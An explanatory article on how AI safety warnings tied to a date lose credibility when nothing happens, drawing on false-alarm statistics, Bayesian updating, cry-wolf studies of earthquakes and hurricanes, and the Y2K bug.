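# Loss of credibility when urgent AI safety warnings do not come true on time

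## What it means for a warning to fail, and what listeners should conclude

When someone predicts a danger by a certain time and nothing happens, listeners may not believe the next warning. People call this problem "crying wolf", after Aesop's fable of the shepherd boy, and researchers have studied it since the 1980s, mostly in connection with storms and other physical hazards. More recently, it has troubled people who warn that advanced artificial intelligence could soon become dangerous, because some of them have predicted when.

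David Krueger, an AI professor who campaigns on AI safety, told MIT Technology Review in December 2025 that if 2027 comes and things still look normal, people will feel that events have falsified the whole worldview. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario published earlier in 2025, had fixed that year in many readers' minds. His remark comes from a set of interviews with safety advocates. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, the interviewer's own newsletter post about them, describes a community on the defensive after OpenAI's GPT-5 model disappointed many users in August 2025. The mood had changed by September 2026, when The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* urged fear and aggressive regulation after a summer in which AI agents had hacked outside companies. Krueger had not retreated, telling the podcast For Humanity in 2026 that less than five years remained to change course.

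A quiet 2027 would contradict only part of the worldview he had in mind. It would not contradict the central claim, that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, though definitions differ) is possible and could escape human control. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Obsolete that the case "isn't about imminence", and Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said that AGI at any time in the next 30 years would justify a large effort now. Their point is logically fair, but many listeners heard the claim and the timeline as one message. Someone who backed a law because they thought the danger was two years away loses that reason if it was fifteen years away, even if the danger is real.

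### False alarms and what they cost

Credibility is how far an audience believes a source's next warning and is ready to act on it. A false alarm is a warning of an event that does not occur in the stated time and place. A missed event is a harmful event that occurs without a warning. The cry-wolf effect is a fall in trust or protective action caused by earlier false alarms.

Weather services measure false alarms in two ways. Suppose that over 1,000 days an office issues 32 storm warnings, that storms follow 8 of them, and that 2 more storms arrive without a warning. The false alarm ratio is the share of warnings that turn out to be false alarms, here 24 of 32, or 75%. The false alarm rate is the share of storm-free days on which the office issued a warning, here 24 of 990, or about 2.4%. The National Weather Service's *Glossary Forecast Verification Metrics* cautions readers against confusing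 the two. The office catches 80% of storms and rarely issues a warning on a storm-free day, yet three in four of its warnings are false alarms, which is common when the event is rare. AI warnings that name a date have no comparable score because nobody keeps an agreed list of them.

Whether 75% is too high depends on the cost-loss ratio, which is the cost of taking precautions divided by the loss they would prevent. If boarding up a shop costs $500 and prevents $10,000 of damage, the ratio is 5%, and the owner saves money on average by boarding up whenever the chance of a damaging storm is above 5%. An owner who acts on accurate warnings of a 10% chance will board up unnecessarily about nine times in ten and still save money on average. According to a National Weather Service directive, forecasters may likewise have good reason to deliberately over-forecast a rare event when missing it would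 have serious consequences, as with fog at airports, even if this causes many false alarms.

In *False Alarms and Near Misses*, a briefing note for the Warning Research Centre at University College London, Mackie writes that a properly constructed warning is not falsified if the danger does not materialise, just as buying fire insurance is not a mistake if the house does not catch fire. The comparison works for warnings that give a probability, but not for those that say the danger will occur by a certain date.

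### Four reasons why nothing happened

When a deadline passes without the predicted harm, the simplest explanation is that the claim was wrong because the mechanism behind it does not exist or is much weaker than the forecaster thought. In that case, listeners should trust the forecaster less on this subject, and perhaps on others where they reason the same way.

The predicted event may also be late because the forecaster understood the mechanism but misjudged its speed. The evidence for this is in the intermediate steps. If a forecast predicted that AI systems would do a day's programming work by one year and run a laboratory by the next, and the programming arrived nine months behind schedule, lateness is a believable explanation. If none of the steps has happened, calling the forecast late adds nothing to saying that it has been wrong so far.

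The psychologist Philip Tetlock scored the predictions of political experts over many years, and Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, recounts how they defended their failures. They commonly argued that a prediction had nearly come true and should not count against them, but almost none asked for the same leniency towards other people who had predicted something that did not occur. Some said that they had "made the right mistake", since it is better to be safe than sorry. When Tetlock adjusted the scores to allow for these defences, the weakest group, experts who explained everything by one big idea, still trailed.

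A warning can also appear to fail because people heeded it. They remove the danger, little visible harm follows, and the threat looks exaggerated afterwards. This is called the preparedness paradox, and the year 2000 computer bug is the standard example. A forecaster can prepare for it by making a conditional forecast, which applies only if, for instance, no government deliberately slows AI development. If a government does slow it, the forecast has not failed, because it was never tested. This defence is stronger when anyone can check the condition, such as whether a named law passed, because a condition as vague as "unless people act" fits almost any outcome.

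Finally, the warning may have given the event a low probability, and the likelier outcome occurred. A forecaster who gives an event a 20% chance expects it not to happen four times in five. *Wrong-Side-of-Maybe Fallacy, Load Theory, Luxury Beliefs, & More* (Brogan, 2022) describes the usual error, credited there to Tetlock's research, of calling a forecast of a 70% chance of rain wrong because the day stayed dry. Judging whether 70% was the right number requires a record of many forecasts, not a single day. A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as the forecasts imply, so that, for example, those given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. Tetlock's experts were not calibrated. He said in an interview, *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* (Knowledge at Wharton), that when they were 90% confident of something, it happened more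 like 70% of the time.

### The most likely year and the middle year

Among people who follow AI, a timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. People usually quote it as a single year, which may be the modal year or the median year. The modal year is the most likely one in the forecast, and the median year is the one by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance. For most technologies these differ, because the event cannot come earlier than now but could easily take decades. The forecast is therefore right-skewed, with most of the probability in the early years and a long tail of later ones. Here is an invented example of such a forecast, made at the start of 2026.

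| Year of arrival | Chance | Chance by the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 15% | 20% |
| 2028 | 12% | 32% |
| 2029 | 10% | 42% |
| 2030 | 8% | 50% |
| 2031 to 2040 | 2.5% a year | 75% |
| After 2040, or never | 25% | 100% |

The modal year is 2027 and the median year is 2030. This forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that the event will not happen by the end of 2027, so a headline that gives the forecast as "2027" is accurate only about the mode.

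If AI does not arrive in those two years, the forecaster removes the first two rows and rescales the remaining 80 points to total 100%. The most likely year moves to the next one, 2028, again at 15%, and the median moves from 2030 to 2034, even though the only new information is that AI did not arrive in two years when it was unlikely to. To an outsider, the forecaster now looks just like a doomsday prophet who postpones the date every year. To tell the two apart, a listener has to know what probability the forecaster gave beforehand to a year in which AI did not arrive.

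The forum post *Consider chilling out in 2028* proposes that people absorbed in the prospect of AI doom reconsider that focus if 2028 still feels much like today. It also suggests that private distress may drive much of the talk, which a quiet 2028 would make easier to see. This is a fair test for anyone who put the probability of a catastrophe by 2027 at 90%, but a weak one for the forecaster in the table. Someone whose median year is 2045 could have hardly any reason to revise their forecast after a quiet 2028.

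### How far belief should fall

Simple arithmetic shows how much a reasonable listener should discount a source after a miss. Suppose the listener thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be calibrated or an alarmist, and the forecaster says that an event has a 20% chance. The true chance is 20% if he is calibrated and 2% if he is an alarmist.

The event does not happen. A calibrated forecaster would see that outcome 80% of the time and an alarmist 98% of the time, so the miss favours the alarmist, though only slightly. By Bayes' rule the listener's belief that the forecaster is calibrated becomes

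(0.5 × 0.80) / (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.98) ≈ 0.45.

It has fallen from 50% to about 45%. After three independent misses the terms are 0.80³ and 0.98³, and belief falls to about 35%.

If the same listener had heard "90%" instead, a single miss would cut their belief that the forecaster is calibrated from 50% to about 9%, because a calibrated forecaster would miss only 10% of the time at that level. It would take eleven independent misses at 20% to lower that belief as much.

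Credibility also includes listeners' readiness to act, which can be calculated from the same figures. Before any miss, a listener who hears "20%" should put the chance of the event at 11%, halfway between the 20% that applies if the forecaster is calibrated and the 2% that applies if the forecaster is an alarmist. The estimate for the next such warning should fall to about 10% after one miss and about 8% after three. The shopkeeper, whose precautions are worthwhile when the chance is above 5%, should keep boarding up the windows until the eighth miss. For a listener who hears "90%", the estimate starts at 46% and drops to 10% after one miss. When the stated probability is low, a success changes belief more than a miss does. If the event follows a 20% warning, belief that the forecaster is calibrated rises from 50% to 91%, because the event was ten times as likely under a calibrated forecaster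 as under an alarmist.

So the loss of credibility depends on the probability the listener heard, which may differ from the one the forecaster gave. Someone who reads the invented timeline as "AGI in 2027" has in effect heard 90% or more, and will judge the forecaster by that number. The forecaster can fairly object that he said 15%, but the objection is weaker if he left the headline uncorrected while it was bringing him an audience.

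The calculation for three misses assumed that they were independent, as they roughly would be if one person had warned of a flood, a bank failure and a crop disease. Repeated misses of one moving date are not independent. Suppose the forecaster's 20% depends entirely on whether present methods are enough to build AGI immediately. If they are not, the event will fail to appear this year, next year and the year after for the same reason. A calibrated forecaster would then see three misses in a row 80% of the time, not 51%, so belief in the forecaster should stay near 45% instead of falling to 35%. Ten commentators who repeat one scenario's date have likewise made only one forecast between them. But a forecaster who gives the same 20% every year is making a separate mistake. The first quiet year was evidence that present methods were not enough, so he should have lowered his number or found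 a new reason for it.

Bayes' rule does not account for how people feel after responding to a false alarm. Mackie reports that they can feel that they have lost face and were foolish to believe it. She also notes that people usually respond no less to the next warning after a single false alarm, provided that the public understands why the false alarm happened.

### What can fall, and for whom

Studies of warnings measure different kinds of loss, and a finding about one may not carry over to another. Some measure stated trust, which is what people say about a source in a survey, while others measure protective action, such as whether people shelter or evacuate when the next warning comes. Before Hurricane Sandy struck the United States in 2012, as Mackie recounts, a resident in its path feared that earlier false alarms would make people "tune out", and the National Weather Service asked anyone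 who thought the storm over-hyped to err on the side of caution. Such fears do not show that anyone stayed put. Simmons and Sutter (2009) examined outcomes in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* and found more deaths and injuries where the local false alarm ratio was higher.

Members of the public can do little to shelter from AI, so political influence is much of what is at stake in AI warnings: whether officials listen, and whose proposals they adopt. Accuracy alone does not determine that influence. White House officials cited the absence of AGI in 2025 as a reason to dismiss the people who had warned of it. But in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, published in 2026, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had long rejected forecasts of AGI within two or three years, argues that these forecasts were wrong and still too influential. He says they crowded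 out calmer predictions, gave the AI companies more power than they deserved, and eventually convinced the government. His premise that the forecasts were wrong is open to dispute, but if he is right about their effect, a warning can gain influence even if its predicted date is wrong.

People who did not make a failed forecast, including those who named no date, can still lose credibility if listeners group them with those who did. Krueger feared this spillover when he spoke of a whole worldview. Spillover can also cross from one subject to another. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists AI with nuclear war, toxic pollution, overpopulation and global warming as technological catastrophes that people expected, and remarks that civilization is still standing. The essay acknowledges that each prediction has its own reasoning, which readers should evaluate separately. A forecast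 of famine in the 1960s and a forecast of AGI share almost no assumptions, so the failure of one is poor evidence about the other. The list is also weak as a track record because nobody would be left to write it if one of the predictions of total destruction had come true.

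## The first studies of false alarms, 1984 to 1998

Bushfire CRC's *Crying Wolf*, an article from an Australian wildfire research centre, retells a version of Aesop's fable in which the shepherd boy told the truth every time, though most people today take the moral to be that he was a liar. Each time a wolf appeared, the boy called and the villagers ran to help, but the wolf fled before they saw it. After several such calls, the villagers decided that there was no wolf and stayed at home, and the wolf made off with a sheep.

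In both versions of the story, the villagers respond less to a warning after earlier ones seemed false, although only the lying boy deserved to lose his credibility. The truthful boy was a victim of the preparedness paradox. To test whether real people behave like the villagers, a researcher needs to measure how people respond to each of at least two warnings of the same danger, where the danger did not occur after the first.

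### Breznitz's electric shocks

*Cry Wolf* (1984) collects a series of laboratory tests by the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz. An experimenter told a participant that an electric shock was coming, measured the participant's fear during the wait, and then called off the shock. The experimenter later announced another shock and measured fear again. Breznitz called the loss of response from one announcement to the next the "false alarm effect". Researchers in this field measured fear by physical signs such as heart rate, so the result did not depend on participants admitting they were afraid.

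Breznitz then varied the pacing of the warnings, the probability of the shock, and whether participants could protect themselves. He also tried to restore credibility by telling participants why an alarm had been false.

When participants could protect themselves, the warning came in three stages, A, B and C, over the three minutes before the shock, and they could act at any point in that time. Breznitz noted that most of those who acted did so right after Warning A, although they could have waited almost three minutes for more information and still acted in time. If people outside the laboratory decide this early, the first announcement of a danger matters most, and later, firmer announcements change few decisions.

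Early decisions also make fear harder to interpret. A participant who has already taken protection has less to fear, so a calm reading in the last minute could mean that the participant either disbelieves the warning or feels safe. Breznitz suspected that the relationship between fear and protective action depended mainly on when participants decided, and in his next experiment he used the instructions to control that timing.

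*Public Perceptions of Flash Flood False Alarms* (Barnes, 2006), a student paper from the University of Colorado, summarises Breznitz's finding as people becoming less willing to respond after repeated false alarms. It also reports the sociologist Thomas Drabek's objection that the laboratory leaves out social context and the media. A participant waiting for a shock had no neighbours to consult and no television to check. The experimenter also controlled both the danger and the warning, which no weather forecaster does. Participants could therefore learn something about the experimenter's intentions from a cancelled shock, while residents learn nothing about a forecaster's intentions when a storm changes course.

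### How closely people match their response to the record

*The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* (Bliss, 1993) later measured the effect in a laboratory, though for a different kind of warning. In the study, 138 students at the University of Central Florida worked on a task while alarms interrupted them. In different parts of the experiment, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, so they answered roughly half the alarms when half were true. More urgent alarms changed response rates only modestly.

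Psychologists call this habit probability matching, and it is usually a poor strategy. Suppose 75% of alarms are true and nothing distinguishes them from the false ones. A student who answers three in four at random makes the right choice 62.5% of the time, while one who answers all of them is right 75% of the time. When only 25% of alarms are true, a student who matches that rate ignores three-quarters of the real ones. That may be acceptable if a missed alarm does little harm, but the shopkeeper, whose precautions are worth taking whenever the chance of damage is above 5%, should still answer every alarm.

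About 10% of Bliss's students responded in an all-or-none way. The others' readiness to act fell far more than a person with a lot at stake could justify. However, the students received repeated alarms in one experiment and could learn how often they were true. People who receive two hurricane warnings in a summer, or one earthquake prediction in a lifetime, have much less evidence of how reliable the warnings are.

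### The earthquake that Iben Browning predicted

An earthquake predicted for December 1990 did not happen, which gave researchers a chance to study a false alarm outside the laboratory. Iben Browning, a business consultant and self-taught climatologist with a doctorate in biology, had predicted a 50% chance of an earthquake of about magnitude 7 in the New Madrid seismic zone within a day or two of 3 December. The zone, which is centred on south-eastern Missouri and extends into neighbouring states, had produced some of the largest earthquakes in American history in the winter of 1811–12. Browning reasoned that the pull of the sun and moon would peak around the predicted date and could set off a fault already close to breaking.

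A panel of earthquake scientists reviewed Browning's prediction in October 1990 and found no scientific basis for it, but by then it had been in the news for months. Press reports had credited him with predicting the earthquake that struck the San Francisco Bay Area in October 1989, which gave anyone who believed them a strong reason to trust his next prediction. Scientists who checked what he had said before the 1989 earthquake found only a general statement that earthquakes were likely around the world at about that time.

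Many people in the region stocked up on supplies or bought earthquake insurance. Schools closed for the predicted date, and television crews gathered in the small town of New Madrid, but no earthquake came.

Browning gave the earthquake a 50% chance. A listener who began undecided about whether he was a calibrated forecaster or an alarmist should have been about 34% confident that he was calibrated after the miss. That confidence should have fallen much further if the listener had heard that an earthquake was almost certain. Either way, the miss gave nobody a reason to trust seismologists less, because they had said publicly, weeks in advance, that the date had no significance. But anyone who remembered only that "the experts" had predicted an earthquake would have wrongly blamed the seismologists.

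L. Erwin Atwood and Ann Marie Major examined the cry-wolf hypothesis using the episode in a study published in 1998. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) lists it among the studies that conclude false alarms have little effect on how people perceive or respond to later warnings. This is reassuring about a single failed date from someone the relevant scientists had disowned. It is weaker evidence of what would have happened if the seismologists had made the prediction themselves, or if Browning had named a new date every year.

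Some preparations were still useful after Browning's date had passed. Closing a school for two days protects nobody once it reopens, but an insurance policy lasts until it lapses, and a strap holding a water heater to the wall stays in place. The New Madrid zone was still at risk of an earthquake, so a household that had made lasting preparations was better protected even though Browning's date was wrong.

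### Two evacuation orders in one summer

In 1996 two hurricanes, Bertha in July and Fran in September, appeared to be heading for South Carolina. The governor ordered almost identical evacuations of the coast for both, but both storms came ashore in North Carolina. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter, geographers at the University of South Carolina, wanted to know whether the first needless evacuation had made people less willing to leave the second time.

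In *Crying Wolf*, an online presentation of the research to emergency managers, Dow (1998) reports that the researchers interviewed residents at the entrances of large grocery and discount stores less than two weeks after Hurricane Fran. The South Carolina sample was 128 people in Hilton Head and 143 in Myrtle Beach, all of whom had been in the area for at least one of the storms. The interviewers asked whether people had left for each hurricane, what had convinced them, and which sources of information they found reliable.

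The evacuation rate rose from 42% for Bertha to 60% for Fran, and 76% of residents made the same choice both times. If those percentages describe the same people, about 21% stayed for Bertha and left for Fran, while only about 3% did the opposite. Even that 3% may have stayed for reasons other than the false alarm. Some people in Hilton Head, which has a single road off the island, put off leaving because of traffic and then found that the storm was heading further north.

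Fran was the stronger storm, which complicates the comparison. Bertha could have made people more sceptical while Fran's strength frightened them more, and the evacuation rates would show only the net effect. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have needed a similar town that faced Fran but had not evacuated for Bertha.

The reasons people gave are better evidence. Those who stayed mostly said they had thought a direct or severe hit unlikely, or that their house was safe. Dow and Cutter also asked whether people would leave if another hurricane approached. About a third said yes, 48% said it depended, and 21% said no. Only a few of those who said no mentioned earlier false alarms, though one complained that "Government leaders cried wolf too often." Of those who said no, 81% had stayed home for both storms, so most had not been put off by a wasted trip. Staying had worked for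 them twice, which may have strengthened an existing habit. Dow was most concerned about this group, which she put at about 30% of residents, more than the 21% who said no.

Dow concluded that crying wolf had played only a minor part in decisions to evacuate, but described a significant loss of credibility for government officials. Between 15% and 18% of people named the Weather Channel, a cable television station, as their most reliable source, against 6% to 8% for the governor's office. Among those who said their next decision would depend on circumstances, fewer than 2% said it would depend on an order from the governor or local officials. But all the interviews took place after Fran. Without a measurement from before Bertha, it is impossible to say how much of that distrust came from the two false alarms, and residents may simply have found a source they preferred.

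Many residents of the South Carolina coast thought little of the governor's advice but left anyway, because the television forecast gave them their own reasons to go. If the governor had been their only source, their low opinion of him could have kept them at home.

### Why the laboratory and the coast gave different answers

Other sources of information probably account for much of the difference. Barnes points out that people can follow a hurricane for some time before it arrives and weigh many considerations. Residents also did not have to take the governor's word that the threat had existed, because Bertha and Fran did damage a short distance up the coast. In Breznitz's laboratory, a cancelled shock left no sign that there had ever been any danger.

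The stakes also differed, since a participant who ignored the experimenter risked an unpleasant shock, while a resident who ignored a hurricane warning risked drowning. When the danger is that great, people can lose much of their confidence in a warning and still decide to leave. Fear, which Breznitz could measure, might therefore fall without any visible change in how many people leave.

Barnes's own survey had similar results to Dow and Cutter's. Of the Denver floodplain residents who answered, 78% said they would prefer more flash flood warnings even if this meant more false alarms, and 77% disagreed that one or two false alarms would reduce their confidence. This is limited evidence, because only 16.5% of those who received the questionnaire returned it, and people who answer a survey about floods may well take flood warnings more seriously than their neighbours. Barnes also cautions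 that people may not do what they say they would.

Barnes also cites a finding that false alarms did not reduce emergency managers' own confidence, but that the managers believed the public would lose confidence. An official who believes this may delay a warning to protect a reputation that was never in much danger, and the delay harms the people who needed the warning. The evidence that people tolerate false alarms is mixed, however, as later research on tornadoes found more signs of a cry-wolf effect.

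### Explaining a false alarm

People who issue a false alarm are usually advised to explain it. *False Alarms and Near Misses* recommends telling the public why the event did not happen, and says this can make people more willing to accept repeated false alarms. Barnes credits Dow and Cutter's work with showing that false alarms do no harm when people understand the event and the reason for the warning. Understanding may well have helped on the South Carolina coast, but Dow describes no comparison between residents who received an explanation and those who did not, so the survey did not test whether it helped.

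Explaining a miss should help restore belief, because listeners have to decide whether the forecaster is unreliable or the danger was real and went elsewhere. If a hurricane was on course for Myrtle Beach and then turned north, the miss is weak evidence against the forecaster, since even a good one cannot always foresee a turn. Listeners could also check this explanation easily, because the damage in North Carolina was on the news. Nobody can check a claim that the disaster very nearly happened, so it should restore much less belief.

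Explaining a false alarm can even lower trust in the next warning. If people learn that a faulty sensor caused the false alarm, they have reason to expect another unless engineers have replaced the sensor.

People often get no explanation for a false alarm. Trainor and colleagues note that American tornado warnings reach the public widely, but that no official or informal mechanism tells people afterwards that a warning was a false alarm, or why. Residents have to work it out from the weather around them. Emergency managers also disagree about how much to say beforehand. Dow described one camp that wanted officials to agree on a single consistent message, and another that wanted to give people more information so they could judge the risk themselves. A single message is simpler to follow, but it gives people less information to help them understand why a forecast was wrong.

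A false alarm is easiest to explain when the danger comes and goes within days. *Warning Fatigue* (Mackie, 2013), a doctoral thesis on Australian bushfires, argues that the studies that found no cry-wolf effect mostly concerned disasters with a rapid onset, and that people may respond differently to a danger they hear warnings about for months. Mackie surveyed people in fire-prone areas from November 2011 to April 2012. The results suggested that media stories about fire during the winter may have tired people of the subject before the first official warnings of the season. Warnings about AI are more like these bushfire warnings than like hurricane warnings. They go on for years, reach most people through the press, and are not followed by anything like a hurricane's landfall farther up the coast, which would show that the danger was real.

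## The year 2000 computer bug: harm prevented or threat exaggerated

Warnings about the year 2000 computer bug, or Y2K, also went on for years and reached most people through the press, but they had a fixed date. From 1 January 2000, many of the world's computers would be unable to distinguish the current year from 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs beforehand. Very little went wrong, and people still disagree about whether the repairs were the reason.

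### A fault in two digits

Programmers in the 1960s saved scarce computer memory by storing years as two digits, so that 1965 became 65. Few expected their programs to still be in use when the century changed.

Suppose a payroll program calculates a child's age by subtracting the last two digits of the birth year from those of the current year. For a child born in 1995, it correctly gets 99 − 95 = 4 in 1999. In 2000 it gets 00 − 95 = −95, and if it drops the minus sign, the child's age becomes 95. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) describes such a case at Berlin's German Opera, where payroll software calculated the ages of employees' young children as 95 and the parents did not get a state family subsidy as a result. Martyn Thomas, a British computing professor, led the consulting firm Deloitte & Touche's international Y2K work for several years in the 1990s.

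Some errors appeared years before 2000, because computers often handle future dates. For example, card machines rejected credit cards that expired in 2000. Engineers also worried about embedded chips, the small processors inside lifts, pipelines and factory machines, many of which track the date.

### Warnings that softened before the date

The computer scientist Robert Bemer tried to raise the alarm in 1971, when there still seemed to be plenty of time, as the historian Zachary Loeb recalls in Newsday. Peter de Jager drew much more attention in 1993 with his article "Doomsday 2000". By 1998 the warnings covered the whole economy. In *Year 2000 Recession?* (1998), the economist Edward Yardeni told readers to prepare for the worst and hope for the best. That June, Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired a special Senate committee on the problem, said he did not know whether it would be a "bump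 in the road" or set off a major worldwide recession, according to FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report*. The National Federation of Independent Business, which represents small American companies, put the worst case at 330,000 small-business failures, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Don’t Wait for Y2K to Get You*.

Australia's Treasury told the cabinet in March 1999 that the foreign ministry's assessment of the Y2K bug was "overly pessimistic" and that the economic effect would probably be small, according to The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour*.

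By late 1999 the officials in charge of repairs also expected much less trouble. John Koskinen, who chaired President Clinton's council on Y2K, told Congress in November that the country's power, telephone and payment systems would make a successful transition, though "not every system will be fixed", according to International Information Programs' *Y2K Council Chairman Koskinen on Year-end Preparations* (1999). The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which coordinated national efforts under the United Nations, had been predicting since September that there would be few if any serious disruptions. Koskinen still worried about small firms that planned to repair their computers only after they broke. In The Christian Science Monitor's *The challenge of Y2K* he said that at worst some of them would go out of business. He had also expected more trouble abroad, and on 1 January he told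 a radio interviewer that he was "pleasantly surprised", according to NPR's *Y2K seems like a joke now*.

Whether Y2K was a false alarm depends partly on which forecast people remember. For those who expected blackouts and a recession, it was a false alarm. Koskinen's November forecast was right about American infrastructure but too pessimistic about other countries.

### What the repairs cost

To repair a system, programmers first had to find every place where it used a date. The most reliable repair was to store all years as four digits. A cheaper technique, called windowing, kept the two digits but made the program read 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019, and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. This only postponed the fault until 2020. Many companies bought new systems instead of repairing their old ones.

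In 1996, repairing business software cost an estimated $1 to $2 per line of code, and a shortage of programmers seemed likely to push the cost above $4 by 1998. The International Y2K Cooperation Center reports that the cost instead fell to a few cents per line because automated tools became very good at finding and correcting the dates.

Estimates of the total vary widely. The figures below come from *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, except the one for private companies worldwide, which comes from the Cooperation Center.

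| Who made the estimate | What it covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Management and Budget | US federal government | $8.34 billion |
| Commerce Department | US government and business | about $100 billion |
| International Data Corporation | United States | $134 billion |
| Gartner Group | United States | $150 to $225 billion |
| International Y2K Cooperation Center | Private companies worldwide | about $200 billion |
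| International Data Corporation | Worldwide | $320 billion |
| A *Newsweek* journalist | Worldwide | $500 billion |

The highest estimate of the cost to the United States is more than twice the lowest, and nobody had agreed on what to count. Part of the bill was for computers and software that some companies would have bought a few years later anyway. Thomas puts the worldwide cost at $300 billion to $500 billion but admits that the evidence for this is poor.

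### What went wrong in 2000

The Senate committee counted hundreds of computer problems in the first two months of 2000. People quickly corrected most of them, and none caused serious disruption. In Delaware, 800 slot machines shut down. A boiler pump failed in the Russian far east and left 8,900 people without heat. A video shop in New York State billed a customer $91,250 for keeping a film for 100 years. Some of the harm came from repairs. According to Thomas, a faulty fix stopped the Pentagon from processing satellite intelligence for two and a half hours.

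The most harmful error on Thomas's list took longer to discover. In January 2000, a computer system in nine British hospitals began to miscalculate the ages of pregnant women, after working correctly for ten years. Because the risk of Down's syndrome depends on the mother's age, more than 150 women received wrong test results, and some at high risk were told they needed no further tests. The fault was discovered only when a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies with the condition.

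The full number of failures is unknown, because organisations had no reason to publicise them. The Senate committee found that 32 countries, including Britain and Germany, had reported no incidents to the official international website, although reliable news services had reported many in those countries. Senator Bennett said that people abroad were simply embarrassed, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*. The unreported failures were probably small, such as a company's broken billing system, because no country could have hidden a long national blackout.

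### The case that people removed a real danger

Koskinen testified in early 2000 that he did not know anyone working on Y2K who thought they had not avoided "a major risk of systemic failure". This is weak evidence on its own, because these people had spent years on the repairs and would not want to think them pointless. Engineers found better evidence when they set clocks forward to see what would happen.

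In 1997 Chrysler tested a car assembly plant in Michigan by setting its clocks forward to simulate the arrival of 2000. The security system locked, so nobody could enter or leave, and the time clocks used for payroll stopped working. A Swedish nuclear utility ran the same test in 1998, expecting no problems, but its computers failed to recognise the date and shut the reactor down. Britain's Ministry of Defence found that its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would not have fired. Thomas, who collects these cases, also reports that BP's exploration business thought a single error on its oil platforms justified the whole cost of its Y2K programme, though he heard this from the consultants who had found the error.

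These tests show that the faults were real, but they are weaker evidence of how much damage the faults would have done. A reactor that shuts down costs its owner money without endangering anyone. The International Y2K Cooperation Center acknowledges that equipment with embedded chips that "failed" a Y2K test would often have given managers incorrect information while the service itself continued.

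The food company Kraft tested 832 factory controllers. About 83 of them used dates, and roughly three of those (4%) had a fault. More than 99% of the equipment was fine, as a sceptic can fairly point out, but Kraft could not tell which controllers were faulty without checking. It would have had to halt production or destroy food wherever it could not be sure a controller worked.

Thomas also describes an accident that comes close to a controlled experiment. Two aluminium plants ran the same software, which subtracted the day of the year from 366 and required a positive answer. On 31 December 1996, the 366th day of a leap year, the answer was zero. One plant shut down immediately, which damaged equipment and delayed production for a long time. Its staff alerted the sister plant in Tasmania, where operators switched to manual control in time and saved millions of dollars. The cause was a leap-year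 error rather than the two-digit year, but the accident shows how a warning reduced the damage from a date fault.

Thomas accepts that people exaggerated the threat. Consultants and suppliers exaggerated it to win sales, and some suppliers refused to certify equipment that they knew contained no clock. Other people thought exaggeration was necessary to get managers to act.

### The case that people exaggerated the threat

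The Australian economist John Quiggin was among a small group of sceptics whom others called "Pollyannas" in 1999. In *Y2K*, he recalls that the group agreed that a few critical systems, where exact dates mattered, needed repair in advance. For most other systems they recommended "fix on failure", which means waiting for something to break and then mending it, as people do with other software errors.

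The sceptics based their forecast partly on what happened during 1999. The research firm Gartner had suggested that about 30% of Y2K failures would occur before 2000, as computers began to handle dates in the new year. Quiggin saw no serious incidents and predicted that the date change would be a non-event, even for schools, businesses and whole countries that had done little to prepare. This risky prediction was largely right, but some failures in 1999 were costly. That December, card machines in Britain rejected valid cards because the machines looked four working days ahead, and retailers claimed to have lost $5 million in sales.

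Quiggin (2005), in *Mini Y2K on the way*, argues that people had clearly overstated the risks, because countries that did little to prepare came to no harm. The International Y2K Cooperation Center compared 50 countries by their Y2K spending, adjusted for the number of automated systems in each. Its index ranges from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria, and neither country suffered serious disruption.

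Many small American firms had done nothing to prepare for the bug. *Most small businesses win their Y2K gamble* (Hoover, 2000) reports that most of an estimated 1.5 million unprepared firms apparently escaped trouble. On 3 January, the first working day of the year, neither the government's small-business agency nor the National Federation of Independent Business received any panicked calls.

The forecasts for embedded chips were the least accurate. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2% to 3% of the chips to fail, or 2,000 to 3,000 in every 100,000. According to the Senate committee, tests in the last quarter of 1999 pointed to 0.001%, or one in every 100,000. The forecast fell before the date arrived, so the repairs cannot explain the whole difference between what people feared and what happened.

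Quiggin (2005) concludes in *The Y2K scare* that most of the money spent on the bug was "unproductive or, at least, misdirected". He also complains that hardly anyone reviewed the results. Australia spent 12 billion Australian dollars, and its Senate's review was five pages long.

### Whether other people's repairs protected the unprepared

Defenders of the repairs reply that the unprepared still had some protection. The Conversation points out that suppliers sent software patches worldwide, so people who did little benefited from others' work. The Senate committee adds that multinational companies repaired their foreign plants, that countries that started late did more in the last two months than outsiders noticed, and that many operators had extra staff ready or switched to manual control. Some countries set their clocks back, which hid the fault for a while.

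This reply is convincing for products that many customers used. Once a manufacturer had fixed a telephone switch for a Swedish buyer, a Bulgarian buyer could use the same fix, and late starters did not have to retest equipment already known to be safe. Repair costs also fell to a few pennies a line of code, which could explain much of the gap between Sweden and Bulgaria, although nobody has measured how much code either country repaired.

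Patches protected only the firms that installed them. The Senate committee's list includes some merchants who had not installed a free upgrade to their CyberCash payment software, and whose customers' cards were charged twice. It also includes a small trucking firm in Portland that had skipped an upgrade and could not open its accounts. These cases also support Quiggin's advice for small firms, because the owners could install the upgrade afterwards and carry on.

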